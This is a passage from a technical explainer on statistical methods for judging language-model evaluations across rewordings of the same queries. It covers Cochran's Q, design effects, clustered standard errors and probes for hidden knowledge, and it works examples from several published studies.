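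The chi-squared test uses all ten scores instead of only the extremes. Its null hypothesis is that the templates have equal accuracy. The model got 224 of 400 answers right, so under that hypothesis the expected count for each template is 22.4 right and 17.6 wrong. The evaluator squares the difference between each template's observed and expected number right and divides it by the expected number, does the same for the number wrong, and adds up the twenty results. Template 9, with 32 right, contributes 9.6²/22.4 + 9.6²/17.6, or about 9.4.

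The total for the ten templates is 24.6. The evaluator compares it with a chi-squared distribution with 9 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of templates. That distribution has a mean of 9 and gives a value above 24.6 with a probability of about 0.003, so the templates differ by more than luck would explain. Templates 9 and 10 account for 18.7 of the 24.6. The first eight show no sign of a difference (a total of 1.2 on 7 degrees of freedom), but this is not a proper test because the evaluator chose those eight after seeing the scores.

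This test also assumes that the answers are independent, but every template uses the same 40 queries. The difficulty of these queries shifts all ten scores in the same direction, so the scores tend to vary less than they would if the answers were independent. The ordinary chi-squared test is therefore usually too conservative when templates share queries.

GSM-Symbolic is a benchmark that makes 50 versions of each of 100 school mathematics problems by changing details such as the numbers. The paper introducing it drew attention to how much scores varied between versions. Llama 3 8B, for example, scored between about 69% and 81%. In a reanalysis, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) compared this variation with what chance would produce if answers were independent. The model's score of 74% on the 100 original problems would then have a 95% interval of roughly 65% to 82%. The observed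 variation was smaller than this calculation predicts, and Ivanova and colleagues suggest this is because answers to versions of the same problem are related. The variation is therefore unremarkable if answers are independent, but a test that accounts for the shared problems could still detect differences between versions.

Cochran's Q is the proper test for right-or-wrong answers to shared queries. Suppose there are k templates. Let Cⱼ be the number of correct answers with template j, C̄ the average of these numbers, and Rᵢ the number of templates in which the model got query i right. Then

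Q = k(k − 1) × Σⱼ(Cⱼ − C̄)² ÷ Σᵢ Rᵢ(k − Rᵢ)

The top of the fraction measures how much the templates' scores differ, and the bottom measures how much answers to the same query disagree. Queries that the model gets right in every template, or wrong in every one, add nothing to either because they don't help distinguish the templates. If the templates are equivalent and there are enough queries, Q follows the same chi-squared distribution as before.

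The totals in the example don't determine Q, because they don't show which queries the model got right. If answers to the same query were no more alike than answers to different ones, Q would be close to 24.6. But if the model got ten queries right in all ten templates, five wrong in all ten, and each of the other 25 right in about half, Q would be 35.0, and the p-value would fall from 0.003 to about 0.00006. With few queries, the evaluator can instead estimate the p-value by shuffling each query's ten answers among the templates thousands of times and counting how often the shuffled Q is at least as large as the real one.

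These calculations don't use the chance level, so a significant difference between templates is not evidence that any of them beats chance. On two-option questions, scores of 20% and 50% would give a significant result just as 50% and 80% would. A small Q is also not evidence that the wording is irrelevant. Model 3 in the table above has a Q of exactly zero, although half of its answers flip.

To test whether wording affects a model's answers to a single query, the evaluator needs several samples per template. If the model answers correctly in five of ten templates, with one sample each, it may be consistently right in those five and consistently wrong in the others, or it may have a 50% chance of being right in each. No statistical test can distinguish these possibilities from ten answers. With 20 samples per template, the first would give scores near 20 or near 0, and the second would give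 scores around 10. The evaluator can then use an ordinary chi-squared test for that query if the samples are independent.

### Differences too small to matter

With enough samples, almost any two wordings will show a statistically significant difference. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked Llama 3 8B whether the statistician R. A. Fisher was great, using two wordings that differed in little more than the full stops after the initials. The model said "yes" 87.0% of the time to one and 94.8% to the other. They drew 168,700 samples per wording, but a standard test would usually detect a difference that size with about 200 per wording.

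They therefore developed a test that compares a new wording with a whole set of rewordings that the evaluator already accepts as equivalent. The evaluator draws m rewordings from the set, samples each one r times, and calculates the share of "yes" answers, p̂ⱼ. The same number of samples from the new wording gives p̂′. The test statistic is the distance to the nearest accepted rewording:

T = minimum over j of |p̂ⱼ − p̂′|

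The evaluator concludes that the new wording is different if T is above a threshold. The procedure sets this threshold together with m and r to limit false positives. In one run, it set them at 26 rewordings, about 192,000 samples of each and a threshold of 0.085. The new wording would then count as different only if its "yes" rate was more than 8.5 percentage points from that of every sampled rewording.

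The accepted rewordings included "Prof." before the name and "worked as a" for "was a". Against this set, the test mostly stopped flagging the change from "RA" to "R.A.". It could still detect a change from "statistician" to "geneticist", and had more power to detect a change to "eugenicist". The result depends heavily on which rewordings the evaluator accepts. Acharyya and colleagues accepted "biostatistician", though a stricter evaluator might say it changes the question.

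The test also needed a budget of at least two million responses in this example for its mathematical guarantee of at most 10% false positives. That guarantee assumes that "yes" rates are spread evenly across the accepted range, which they were not. The whole experiment used more than 20 million responses, which cost only about $200 because the model was so small. The method compares "yes" rates rather than accuracy, but the two are the same for a factual query whose correct answer is "yes".

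In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) use a permutation test for free-form answers. They sample equal numbers of answers to two prompts and convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then compare how similar the answers to the original prompt are to one another with how similar they are to the answers to the new prompt. Randomly reassigning the answers to the two prompts shows how large a difference would arise by chance. A significant result means that the answers have changed in meaning, but the number of correct answers may stay the same, since a model may replace one wrong answer with another.

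## Why can a model be right in one phrasing and wrong in another?

A language model gives every possible continuation a score and turns the scores into probabilities. Rewording a question changes the scores. A small change can put a wrong answer first if the correct answer was only slightly ahead, but not if it was far ahead.

### Margins and shifts

A simple model makes this more precise. For a given query, let the margin m be the score of the correct answer minus the score of its best rival, averaged over phrasings. Each phrasing j adds a shift sⱼ, which can help or hurt the correct answer. A model that always gives the answer with the highest score is then right when

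m + sⱼ > 0

The table applies this to four invented two-option queries, each in five phrasings with shifts of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2.

| Query | Margin | Lead of the correct answer in each phrasing | Phrasings answered correctly | Average accuracy when sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 | 91% |
| B | 0.5 | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 | 3 | 58% |
| C | −1.5 | −3.5, −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 26% |
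| D | −3 | −5, −4, −3, −2, −1 | 0 | 9% |

The model consistently produces the correct answer to query A. Query B has a small positive margin, so its answer is extractable, but the model doesn't produce it consistently. The answer to query C is also extractable, but only from one phrasing, and the model favors the wrong answer on average.

The last column shows what happens when the model picks its answer at random according to the probabilities. With two options and scores on the model's usual logarithmic scale,

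P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(m + sⱼ)/T))

where T is the temperature, a setting that controls the amount of randomness. The table uses T = 1. As T approaches zero, the model always gives the answer with the highest score. At T = 1, a lead of 0.5 produces the correct answer only 62% of the time. Even on query A, the model gives the wrong answer 27% of the time in the least favorable phrasing.

Sampling can lower accuracy more when the answer is free-form. The correct answer may be the most probable at 30%, while dozens of wrong answers share the other 70%. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David et al., 2025) tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on difficult factual questions. Accuracy averaged 21.2% when the models always chose the most probable next word, and 13.3% for answers picked at random from their samples.

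Rewording a question often shifts the model towards a particular option, whether or not that option is correct. A shift towards "yes", for example, helps on questions where "yes" is correct and hurts on the others. As a result, many answers can flip without changing the score.

A strong enough push towards one answer can hide almost all of a model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked the very small model Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, and the others contained one change that made them invalid. The model answered "yes" every time and so scored 50%. But in 88.7% of random pairs of one valid and one invalid conclusion, its score for "yes" minus its score for "no" was larger for the valid one. Subtracting the same constant from every difference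 raised accuracy to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt worked about as well, mainly because they removed the push towards "yes".

Villuri and colleagues then varied the wording, the answer labels and the order of the options for five models. In the 90 configurations with meaningful labels, accuracy fell steadily as the shift grew (rank correlation −0.93). The models' ability to rank valid conclusions above invalid ones changed much less. This is good evidence for the margin-and-shift model, although the tasks were artificial and the largest model had 8 billion parameters. With the main prompt, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models showed almost no shift towards either answer.

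The simple model failed when the labels were arbitrary, with "B" meaning that the conclusion followed and "A" that it did not. With one order of the options, Qwen3-4B ranked the valid conclusion higher in only 3% of pairs. It could evidently tell valid from invalid conclusions but attached the labels the wrong way round, and subtracting a constant can't correct that.

A shift could also explain the invented example from the first section. Suppose the first eight templates push the model strongly towards whichever option comes first. With each of these templates, it would get about 20 of the 40 queries right, however accurate it would be without the push. If templates 9 and 10 have no such push, the margins determine the answers, and the model gets 32 right. The evaluator can check this explanation by counting how often the model chose the first option with each template.

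### Cues that resemble the training text

Some answers may change because a model can retrieve a fact only when the question resembles the text it learned the fact from. *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) used reworded questions to study what models know. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues studied consistency across paraphrases in 2021.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the band Oasis playing its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the original passage up to the point where the answer appears, then asked it to continue the text in one task and to answer a question in the other. They counted a fact as "encoded" if more than half of the model's responses were correct in at least one task.

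A fact counted as "known" only if the model passed the same threshold on each of four ordinary questions, asked without the passage. Two differently worded questions followed the order of the text, such as asking where Oasis first played, and two reversed it, such as asking which band first played at the Boardwalk.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they failed to recall 26–34%. With reasoning, the failures fell to 11–12%. Rare facts were especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% from the most visited, but it could recall only 63.3% of the encoded rare facts, compared with 84.6% of the encoded popular ones.

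The definitions partly explain these gaps, because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes one of two tests, but counts as known only if it passes all four. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each test, it would encode 1 − 0.1² = 99% of facts and know only 0.9⁴ = 66%, even if the passage made no difference. With an 80% chance, it would be 96% and 41%. A modest difference in pass rates between popular and rare facts would therefore look small for encoding and large for recall, as it did in the study.

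The comparison between the two directions avoids this problem because each had the same number of tests. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the questions followed the order of the text and 74% when they reversed it, a milder form of the Reversal Curse. When Calderon and colleagues turned the questions into multiple choice, the reversed ones were no harder. The models could recognize answers they had trouble producing, which suggests they had stored the link between the two names but could not always retrieve it in the reverse direction.

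The evidence that paraphrasing alone blocks retrieval is weaker. Calderon and colleagues compared wordings close to the Wikipedia text with more natural ones and found no significant difference in any of 104 tests. But these tests compared overall score distributions, so they could miss facts that the model retrieves with only one of the two wordings.

### Phrasings that ask something else

Two wordings may also differ in meaning. Campese and Lauriola, in *Exploring Coherence of LLMs in Multilingual Question Answering*, had three language models reword 1,000 factual questions in six languages, with nine rewordings per language. They checked 300 of the English and Italian rewordings by hand and found that about 95% were equivalent to the original.

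Even if only 5% of rephrasings change a question's meaning, 37% of sets of nine (1 − 0.95⁹) will contain at least one that does, assuming the errors are independent. A model that answers every phrasing correctly as worded would then seem inconsistent on those sets.

Ambiguity can be hard to notice because people fill in the intended meaning. Campese and Lauriola treat "How many calories in a cucumber?" and "calories cucumber" as equivalent. But a reasonable reply to the second might give the calories per 100 grams, and a marker whose answer key has the figure for a whole cucumber would mark it wrong. The evaluator should check phrasings for ambiguity before seeing the model's answers. If the evaluator checked only the phrasings the model got wrong, its score would be unfairly high, because flawed phrasings that it got right by luck would stay in the test.

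### Correct answers in unexpected words

A model may also favor the correct answer in different words from the evaluator's. This is a particular risk with likelihood scoring. A model may give a high probability to "streak test" and a low one to "drag an edge of the mineral across a tile", even though both describe the same procedure.

Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* by training models from scratch on differently worded versions of the same documents. They trained one model with a billion parameters on the original English, and another on the same text after a language model had translated it into Spanish and back. On ARC-Easy, the easier companion to ARC-Challenge, the first model scored 72.3% and the second 70.0%.

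The researchers then applied a method they call ParaEval, in which a language model writes several paraphrases of every option. If aᵢⱼ is the j-th wording of option i and q is the question, the option's score is that of its most probable wording:

score of option i = maximum over j of log P(aᵢⱼ | q)

With this method, the two models scored 70.4% and 70.3%. The gap between models trained on English and on Spanish also shrank on every multiple-choice benchmark tested.

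The method can also lower scores. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, the billion-parameter English model's score fell from 44.4% to 41.3%. Better wording makes wrong options more attractive too, so some of the model's original score probably came from rejecting awkwardly written options.

In another experiment, Janeiro and colleagues replaced only the correct option with its most probable paraphrase. Accuracy rose by about 8 points for the smallest models and 14 for the larger ones, and they take this as evidence that many errors come from wording. But a model with no knowledge of the answers would also gain from this change. If all the scores were random and independent, a correct option with six wordings would outscore three wrong options with one wording each 6/9, or 67%, of the time, compared with 25% before.

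ParaEval largely avoids this by giving every option up to six wordings, though some options can still have more wordings than others after the program removes duplicates. The paraphrasing model also answers the question itself, and the researchers add its answer as a wording only if that answer is correct, which may favor the correct option. An evaluator who wants to compare the score with chance should give each option the same number of wordings and produce them all by the same method.

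### Correct answers that a model never gives

*Inside-Out* examines cases in which a model may hold information that it does not express. Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones. For a phrasing q, they take every pair of one correct and one plausible wrong answer and calculate

K(q) = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all pairs

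A model's knowledge of a fact is the average of K(q) over all phrasings of the question. Knowledge is perfect if the model ranks the correct answer above the incorrect one in every pair, for every phrasing.

The result depends on how the answers are scored. Gekhman and colleagues used three "external" scores based on the model's output probabilities. Two measured how likely the model was to generate the answer, with and without an adjustment for length. For the third, they showed the model a proposed answer and measured the probability that it would call the answer correct. The "internal" score came from a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's hidden states (the numbers it computes while processing the text) to predict whether an answer is correct.

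The study asked Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B about 1,700 questions each, on people's spouses, the authors of books, the makers of products and the record labels of musicians. For each question, it drew 1,000 samples at a temperature of 1 and added the correct answer to the candidates if it had not appeared. On average, measured knowledge was 40% higher in relative terms with the probe than with the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

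One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Pairing each of the two correct candidates with each of the four wrong ones gave eight pairs. The generation probabilities ranked the correct candidate higher in three of these pairs, and the probe did so in all eight.

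For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 samples. The share was 7.2% under a stricter count that also required a generation probability below 1% and no correct answer in any other form. A model that gave the correct answer 0.3% of the time would miss it in all 1,000 samples only about 5% of the time, so the true rates of giving the correct answer to these questions were probably below 0.3%.

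Gekhman and colleagues measured these rates with only one phrasing per question because the experiment was already expensive, although the definition averages over all phrasings. They did not test whether asking about "the Volvo B58 bus", for instance, would have produced the answer. Calderon and colleagues, three of whom also worked on *Inside-Out*, later suggested that what looks like hidden knowledge may be knowledge that a model can recall only in the right context.

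### Whether a probe finds knowledge or adds it

A probe learns from examples of correct and incorrect answers, so it may contribute information that the model lacks. To guard against this, Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on separate questions and removed overlaps with the test facts, so it could not memorize the answers. They also trained it on pairs of correct and incorrect answers to the same question, mostly questions the model could answer. This made it harder for the probe to succeed by learning which questions were easy.

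Even with these precautions, a probe could still learn what correct answers tend to look like. Villuri and colleagues asked models to write conclusions to logical arguments and found that ten simple features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as a probe did. Many of the wrong answers were fragments, which are easy to spot. The names in *Inside-Out* offer fewer such clues, but a classifier given only the text of the questions and answers would still be a useful comparison.

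A probe may also be more accurate than a model's answers even if it finds little information that the model's output probabilities lack. On the yes/no task, Villuri and colleagues' probe ranked 96.4% of pairs correctly for Qwen3-0.6B, compared with 88.7% for the model's output scores. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage was less than one percentage point. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) also found that hidden states added only a little information about errors beyond what was available from the output.

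Studies disagree on whether a model's hidden states predict the right answers to multiple-choice questions better than its output does. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2025) found that probes, which are classifiers trained on hidden states, consistently beat the answers of two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. But *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on three knowledge benchmarks and found that a simple readout of the hidden states did worse than the best output-based method in all 36 combinations of model and benchmark. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the readout did better for 11 of the 12 models. Armstrong and colleagues estimated their readout from only 50 questions, whereas Park and colleagues trained a classifier on each dataset,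 which gave it more chance to learn features of that dataset.

Some evidence suggests that hidden states contain information specific to the model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Probes that used another model's hidden states generally did just as well, probably because the same questions were difficult for both models. But on factual questions where one model was right and the other wrong, predictions from a model's own hidden states were about 5% better. There was no such advantage in mathematics. The factual result makes it harder to attribute everything a probe finds to the question itself, but predicting whether a model will succeed is easier than identifying the correct answer.

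### What should count as knowing?

Campese and Lauriola take the generous view that a model knows a fact if any wording can draw it out. If the model can answer one of nine rewordings of a question, they write, "then it has the knowledge to answer all of the 9". Janeiro and colleagues use each option's best wording for a similar reason, which is to find out whether the model knows the fact in any form.

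This view is strongest when the answer is hard to guess. If a model repeatedly and correctly names an obscure musician's record label when asked in one phrasing, and that phrasing contains no clue, the model must have stored the information. The view also suits the tests for hazardous knowledge described in the first section.

A correct answer in one phrasing is much weaker evidence that the model knows the answer when the query has only two options. Someone guessing independently in nine phrasings would get at least one right 99.8% of the time. Drawing more samples from the successful phrasing does not help, because a phrasing that pushes the model towards the first option will produce the correct answer every time that option is correct. To rule this out, the evaluator has to test the phrasing on many queries, with each option correct equally often.

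Calderon and colleagues take the stricter view that a model knows a fact only if it answers correctly across different wordings and in both directions. This standard is closer to what ordinary users need, and it excludes a model that can complete a familiar sentence but can't use the fact in any other context. However, a single ambiguous phrasing or marking error can make a model fail on a fact that it would reliably give to any user.

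The "extractable" standard, which requires a correct answer in at least one phrasing, is better for judging whether a model contains a piece of information. The "consistently produced" standard, which requires a correct answer in every phrasing, is better for judging whether people can rely on getting it. Both depend on how many phrasings the evaluator tries. A model with an independent 10% chance of answering correctly in each phrasing will succeed at least once in 34% of tests with four phrasings and 65% of tests with ten. A model with a 90% chance will succeed in every phrasing in 66% of tests with four and 35% of tests with ten. Adding phrasings therefore makes the same model more likely to meet the first standard and less likely to meet the second.

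## Do ten phrasings of one question count as ten pieces of evidence?

Suppose an evaluator asks a model in ten different wordings whether gold or lead is denser, and the model correctly answers "gold" every time. If each answer were a separate coin toss, the probability of getting all ten right would be 1/2¹⁰, so the binomial test gives p = 1/1,024, or about 0.001. But a model that has no information about density might give the same answer to every wording. If that answer is equally likely to be "gold" or "lead", the probability of a perfect score is 0.5, and a hundred more phrasings would not lower it.

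### What a single query can show

Models often repeat wrong answers. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took trivia and science questions that a model had answered wrongly and drew 15 more answers to each. They called an error self-consistent if all the answers meant the same thing. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

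Those answers all came from one wording per question. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) tested models on yes/no questions in several wordings. Strong models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini gave nearly the same answer every time, while weaker models such as Llama 3.1 split their answers more evenly.

Swapping the order of the options exposes a preference for one position, but not a preference for the word "gold", because gold is correct in all ten phrasings. To detect that preference, the evaluator needs matched questions where "gold" is the wrong answer, such as "Which is less dense, gold or lead?" and "Which is denser, gold or platinum?"

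Matched queries help because each one gives a guessing model another chance to be wrong. If a guesser may answer every wording of a query the same way, one two-option query can never give a p-value below 0.5. Five queries, all answered correctly, give a p-value of 1/32, or 0.031, provided that the guesses are independent across queries. Asking each of the five in ten wordings does not lower that p-value.

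For an open-ended query, the evaluator can compare the probability of the correct answer with those of plausible wrong answers, as Gekhman and colleagues did in their study of hidden knowledge. Suppose a model gives a musician's actual record label a higher probability than 19 other labels. If only knowledge could raise the correct label above the others, a model without that knowledge would rank it first one time in 20, so this single query gives p = 0.05. That condition is hard to meet because large labels appear in more text than small ones, and a model may give a large label a higher probability for any musician.

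Dong, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models*, corrected for such preferences. To test whether a model knows that Shakespeare was a playwright, they calculated the probability of "playwright" and its synonyms over many wordings and compared it with two baselines. One baseline used the same relation with other people ("Dante worked as a"), and the other used Shakespeare with other relations ("Shakespeare married a"). With s for the subject, r for the relation and o for the answer, the score is

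√[ P(o | s, r)/P(o | r) × P(o | s, r)/P(o | s) ]

A score of 1 means the model is no more likely to give the answer than the baselines predict. The correction is incomplete, though. Dong and colleagues mention that a model can correctly guess that the actor Jean Marais spoke French because his name sounds French. The name would raise the probability of "French" above both baselines, so a guess would still score above 1. Asking about people with French names whose native language isn't French would be a better control.

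### The design effect

With many queries, a consistent guesser is less of a problem, because the lucky and unlucky guesses tend to cancel. But ten answers to one query still carry less information than answers to ten different queries. How much less depends on ρ, the correlation between answers to the same query. ρ is 0 if success in one phrasing is unrelated to success in another, and 1 if the model gets each query right in every phrasing or in none.

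Suppose there are N queries in m phrasings each, and each answer has variance σ². The variance of the number of correct answers to one query is the sum of the m separate variances plus a covariance of ρσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of answers:

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the queries are independent, the variance of the total over all N is N times as large. Dividing by (Nm)² gives the variance of the average score:

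variance of the average = σ²/(Nm) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first part, σ²/(Nm), is what the variance would be if the answers were independent. The factor in brackets is the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) traces the idea to the statistician Leslie Kish, who developed it for surveys that sample several people from each neighborhood. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent answers that would be equally informative.

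Suppose ρ is 0.2 in the invented example of 40 queries and ten templates. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 400 answers carry about as much information as 143 independent ones. The standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in the average, is 2.5 percentage points for 400 independent guesses. Multiplying it by √2.8 gives 4.2 points. The model's score of 56% is then 1.4 standard errors above chance instead of 2.4, and the p-value rises from 0.009 to about 0.08. A ρ of 0.13 would be enough to raise the p-value above 0.05.

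The figure of 0.08 is approximate. Putting the effective sample size into a binomial calculation, with 80 correct out of 143, gives p = 0.09. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), which applies the design effect to prompts built from templates and paraphrases, calls this kind of calculation a heuristic. It recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each query has its own probability of success.

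Each added template raises the effective sample size by less than the one before, and the total can never exceed N/ρ. With ρ = 0.2, 40 queries are equivalent to at most 200 independent answers, however many templates the evaluator writes. Ten templates give 143 and a hundred give 192. An evaluator who can collect 400 answers would estimate the average more precisely by asking 400 different queries once each than by asking 40 queries ten ways.

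Measured correlations can be 0.2 or higher. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, four models answered each of 120 prompts five times. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, which gives a design effect of 5.9. The 2,400 answers therefore carried as much information as about 407 independent ones.

Two tests can have the same average score but differ in how strongly answers to the same question are correlated. In NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a set of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables of penguins and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. Their results varied less within each penguin question, and more from one penguin question to another, than they did on the logic questions. Repeating a penguin question would therefore add less information than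 repeating a logic question.

### Clustered standard errors

An evaluator can estimate the effect of the correlation from the data instead of assuming a value for ρ. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences for observations that come in related groups. Let s_ic be the score of answer i in cluster c, s̄ the average score, n the total number of answers, and SE the ordinary standard error. Then

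SE_clustered = √[ SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) ]

Here each query is a cluster. For each pair of answers to the same query, the sum includes the product of their deviations from the average. This product is positive when both answers are right or both are wrong, and negative when one is right and the other wrong. If the answers are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If a model gets the same result for every phrasing of a query, each query counts as a single observation.

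When every query has the same number of phrasings, the calculation is simpler. If Rᵢ is the number of phrasings in which the model gets query i right, and R̄ is the average of these numbers, the formula is almost exactly

SE_clustered = √[ Σᵢ(Rᵢ − R̄)² ] ÷ (Nm)

Suppose that in the invented example the model gets 7 queries right with all ten templates, 22 with six templates and 11 with two. It then gives 224 correct answers, so R̄ is 5.6. The sum of squares is 7 × 4.4² + 22 × 0.4² + 11 × 3.6² = 281.6. Dividing its square root, 16.8, by 400 gives a standard error of 0.042, or 4.2 percentage points. This matches the earlier result because the correlation in this pattern is also about 0.2. The p-value is again about 0.08, so the evaluator can no longer claim at the 5% level that the model is above chance on average over the ten templates.

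The correction does not affect the score of a single template. Each query appears only once in each template, so the template's 40 answers can still be independent.

Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test with fewer questions per passage, it was 1.10 times the ordinary one. The closest parallel to ten phrasings is MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Its ratio was 1.88, which implies a design effect of about 3.5 and a correlation of about 0.28.

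Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters. *GYROval* (2026) gives about 50 as the usual minimum, and puts the false positive rate of a nominal 5% test at 8–12% with 11 to 20 clusters. Forty queries are slightly too few by that standard. With only one query, Rᵢ equals R̄ and the formula gives a standard error of zero, so the method fails.

Evaluators can also fit a statistical model with a random effect for each query. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) explains that the simplest such model assumes the same correlation within every cluster, while Miller's formula does not. If the two methods give different standard errors, answers may be more alike for some queries than for others.

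### Resampling whole queries

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new data sets from the original one. The evaluator draws 40 queries at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps all ten answers to each. The evaluator then calculates the average score and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of these averages is an approximate 95% interval, which for the pattern above runs from about 48% to 64%. The software library *evalci* (2026) includes this method for repeated answers to one question. Drawing the 400 answers separately would ignore the correlation between answers to the same query and make the interval too narrow.

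Permutation tests need the same precaution. With two options and a randomly assigned key, a model without knowledge is as likely to get one set of results on a query as the same set with right and wrong swapped. The evaluator can therefore toss a coin for each query and, on heads, reverse all ten of its results together. For the pattern above, about 9% of such reversals give a total of 224 or more, so p is about 0.09. For the single query about gold, the only possible outcomes are ten right or ten wrong, so p = 0.5.

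### Repeated samples and new phrasings

An evaluator can collect more answers by asking new queries, writing new phrasings or sampling the same phrasing again. Messing gives a formula that shows what each of these achieves. For one model at one temperature, with N queries, V phrasings and R samples of each combination, it simplifies to

variance of the average = A/N + B/V + C/(NV) + D/(NVR)

The letters stand for the sources of variation in the table.

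| Source of variation | More queries reduce it | More phrasings reduce it | More samples per phrasing reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: some queries are harder than others | yes | no | no |
| B: some phrasings work better overall | no | yes | no |
| C: some phrasings suit some queries | yes | yes | no |
| D: the model's answers vary at random | yes | yes | yes |

The second row matters only for claims about phrasings the evaluator did not try. Even without it, new phrasings are better than repeated samples for estimating an average over phrasings, because they reduce two of the remaining sources of variance instead of one. Suppose the difficulty of the query accounts for 20% of the variance in answers, the match between query and phrasing for 30%, and random variation for 50%. Answers to different phrasings of a query then have a correlation of 0.2, while repeated answers to the same phrasing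 have a correlation of 0.5. With 40 queries, ten phrasings of each are equivalent to 143 independent answers. Ten samples of a single phrasing of each are equivalent to only 73, and they provide information about only that phrasing.

Each additional sample of the same query reduces the variance of the average score by less. In Miller's example, the probability of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across queries. Two samples per query then reduce the variance by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number can reduce it by more than two thirds. When a model answers with a single letter and the evaluator can see its probabilities, scoring each query by the probability of the correct letter gives the full reduction without repeated sampling.

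Lowering the temperature also removes random variation, but Miller advises against it. In the same example, a model at temperature zero would correctly answer every query for which its probability of being right was above one half, and get all the others wrong. The variance between queries would triple, from 1/12 to 1/4. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports a similar trade-off when comparing models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code. At a temperature of 0.8, most of the noise came from random variation in the answers, and at 0.2 most came from the choice of questions, but the total was about the same.

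Wang found that random variation in the answers was usually the larger source of noise, and recommended averaging over repeated samples to reduce it. That advice applies to comparisons between two models on the same questions, where much of the effect of question difficulty cancels out, unlike in a comparison of one model with chance.

Messing compared ways to use a fixed number of queries on the MMLU benchmark. Asking each question three times in one wording produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as adding new questions until they ran out and then adding wordings. With more queries, this second method also had about half the error of asking each question once in one wording, because that approach could not improve after it had used every question.

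Repeated samples can also make a score look more precise than it is. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of computer tasks, the published intervals reflect only the variation between repeated attempts at the same 89 tasks. These intervals don't overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighboring models in the ranking. When Messing also accounted for the choice of tasks and for differences in the software through which the models worked, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

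An evaluator can treat the difficulty of the 40 test queries as fixed when measuring accuracy on those queries, but should count it as a source of error when testing whether the model's answers reflect any knowledge. If one coin toss settled the model's answer to each query and the model then gave that answer every time, it would have about a 44% chance of getting more than half of the 40 queries right. In that case, its accuracy on them would really be above 50%, and enough repeated samples would make the result highly significant, even though every answer was a guess.

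### Intervals for small tests

Confidence intervals built from clustered standard errors usually rely on the normal approximation, which treats the average score as following a bell curve. The central limit theorem justifies this for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how well the approximation works for small ones. They drew 100 values for a model's true accuracy, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and simulated 200 data sets for each value at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000. They then checked how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. A 95% interval should contain it 95% of the time.

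The normal approximation gave intervals that were too narrow. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The approximation is worst for scores near 0% or 100%. If a model answers all of ten different queries correctly, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval contains only 100%. The ordinary bootstrap's intervals also contained the true value too rarely in small samples.

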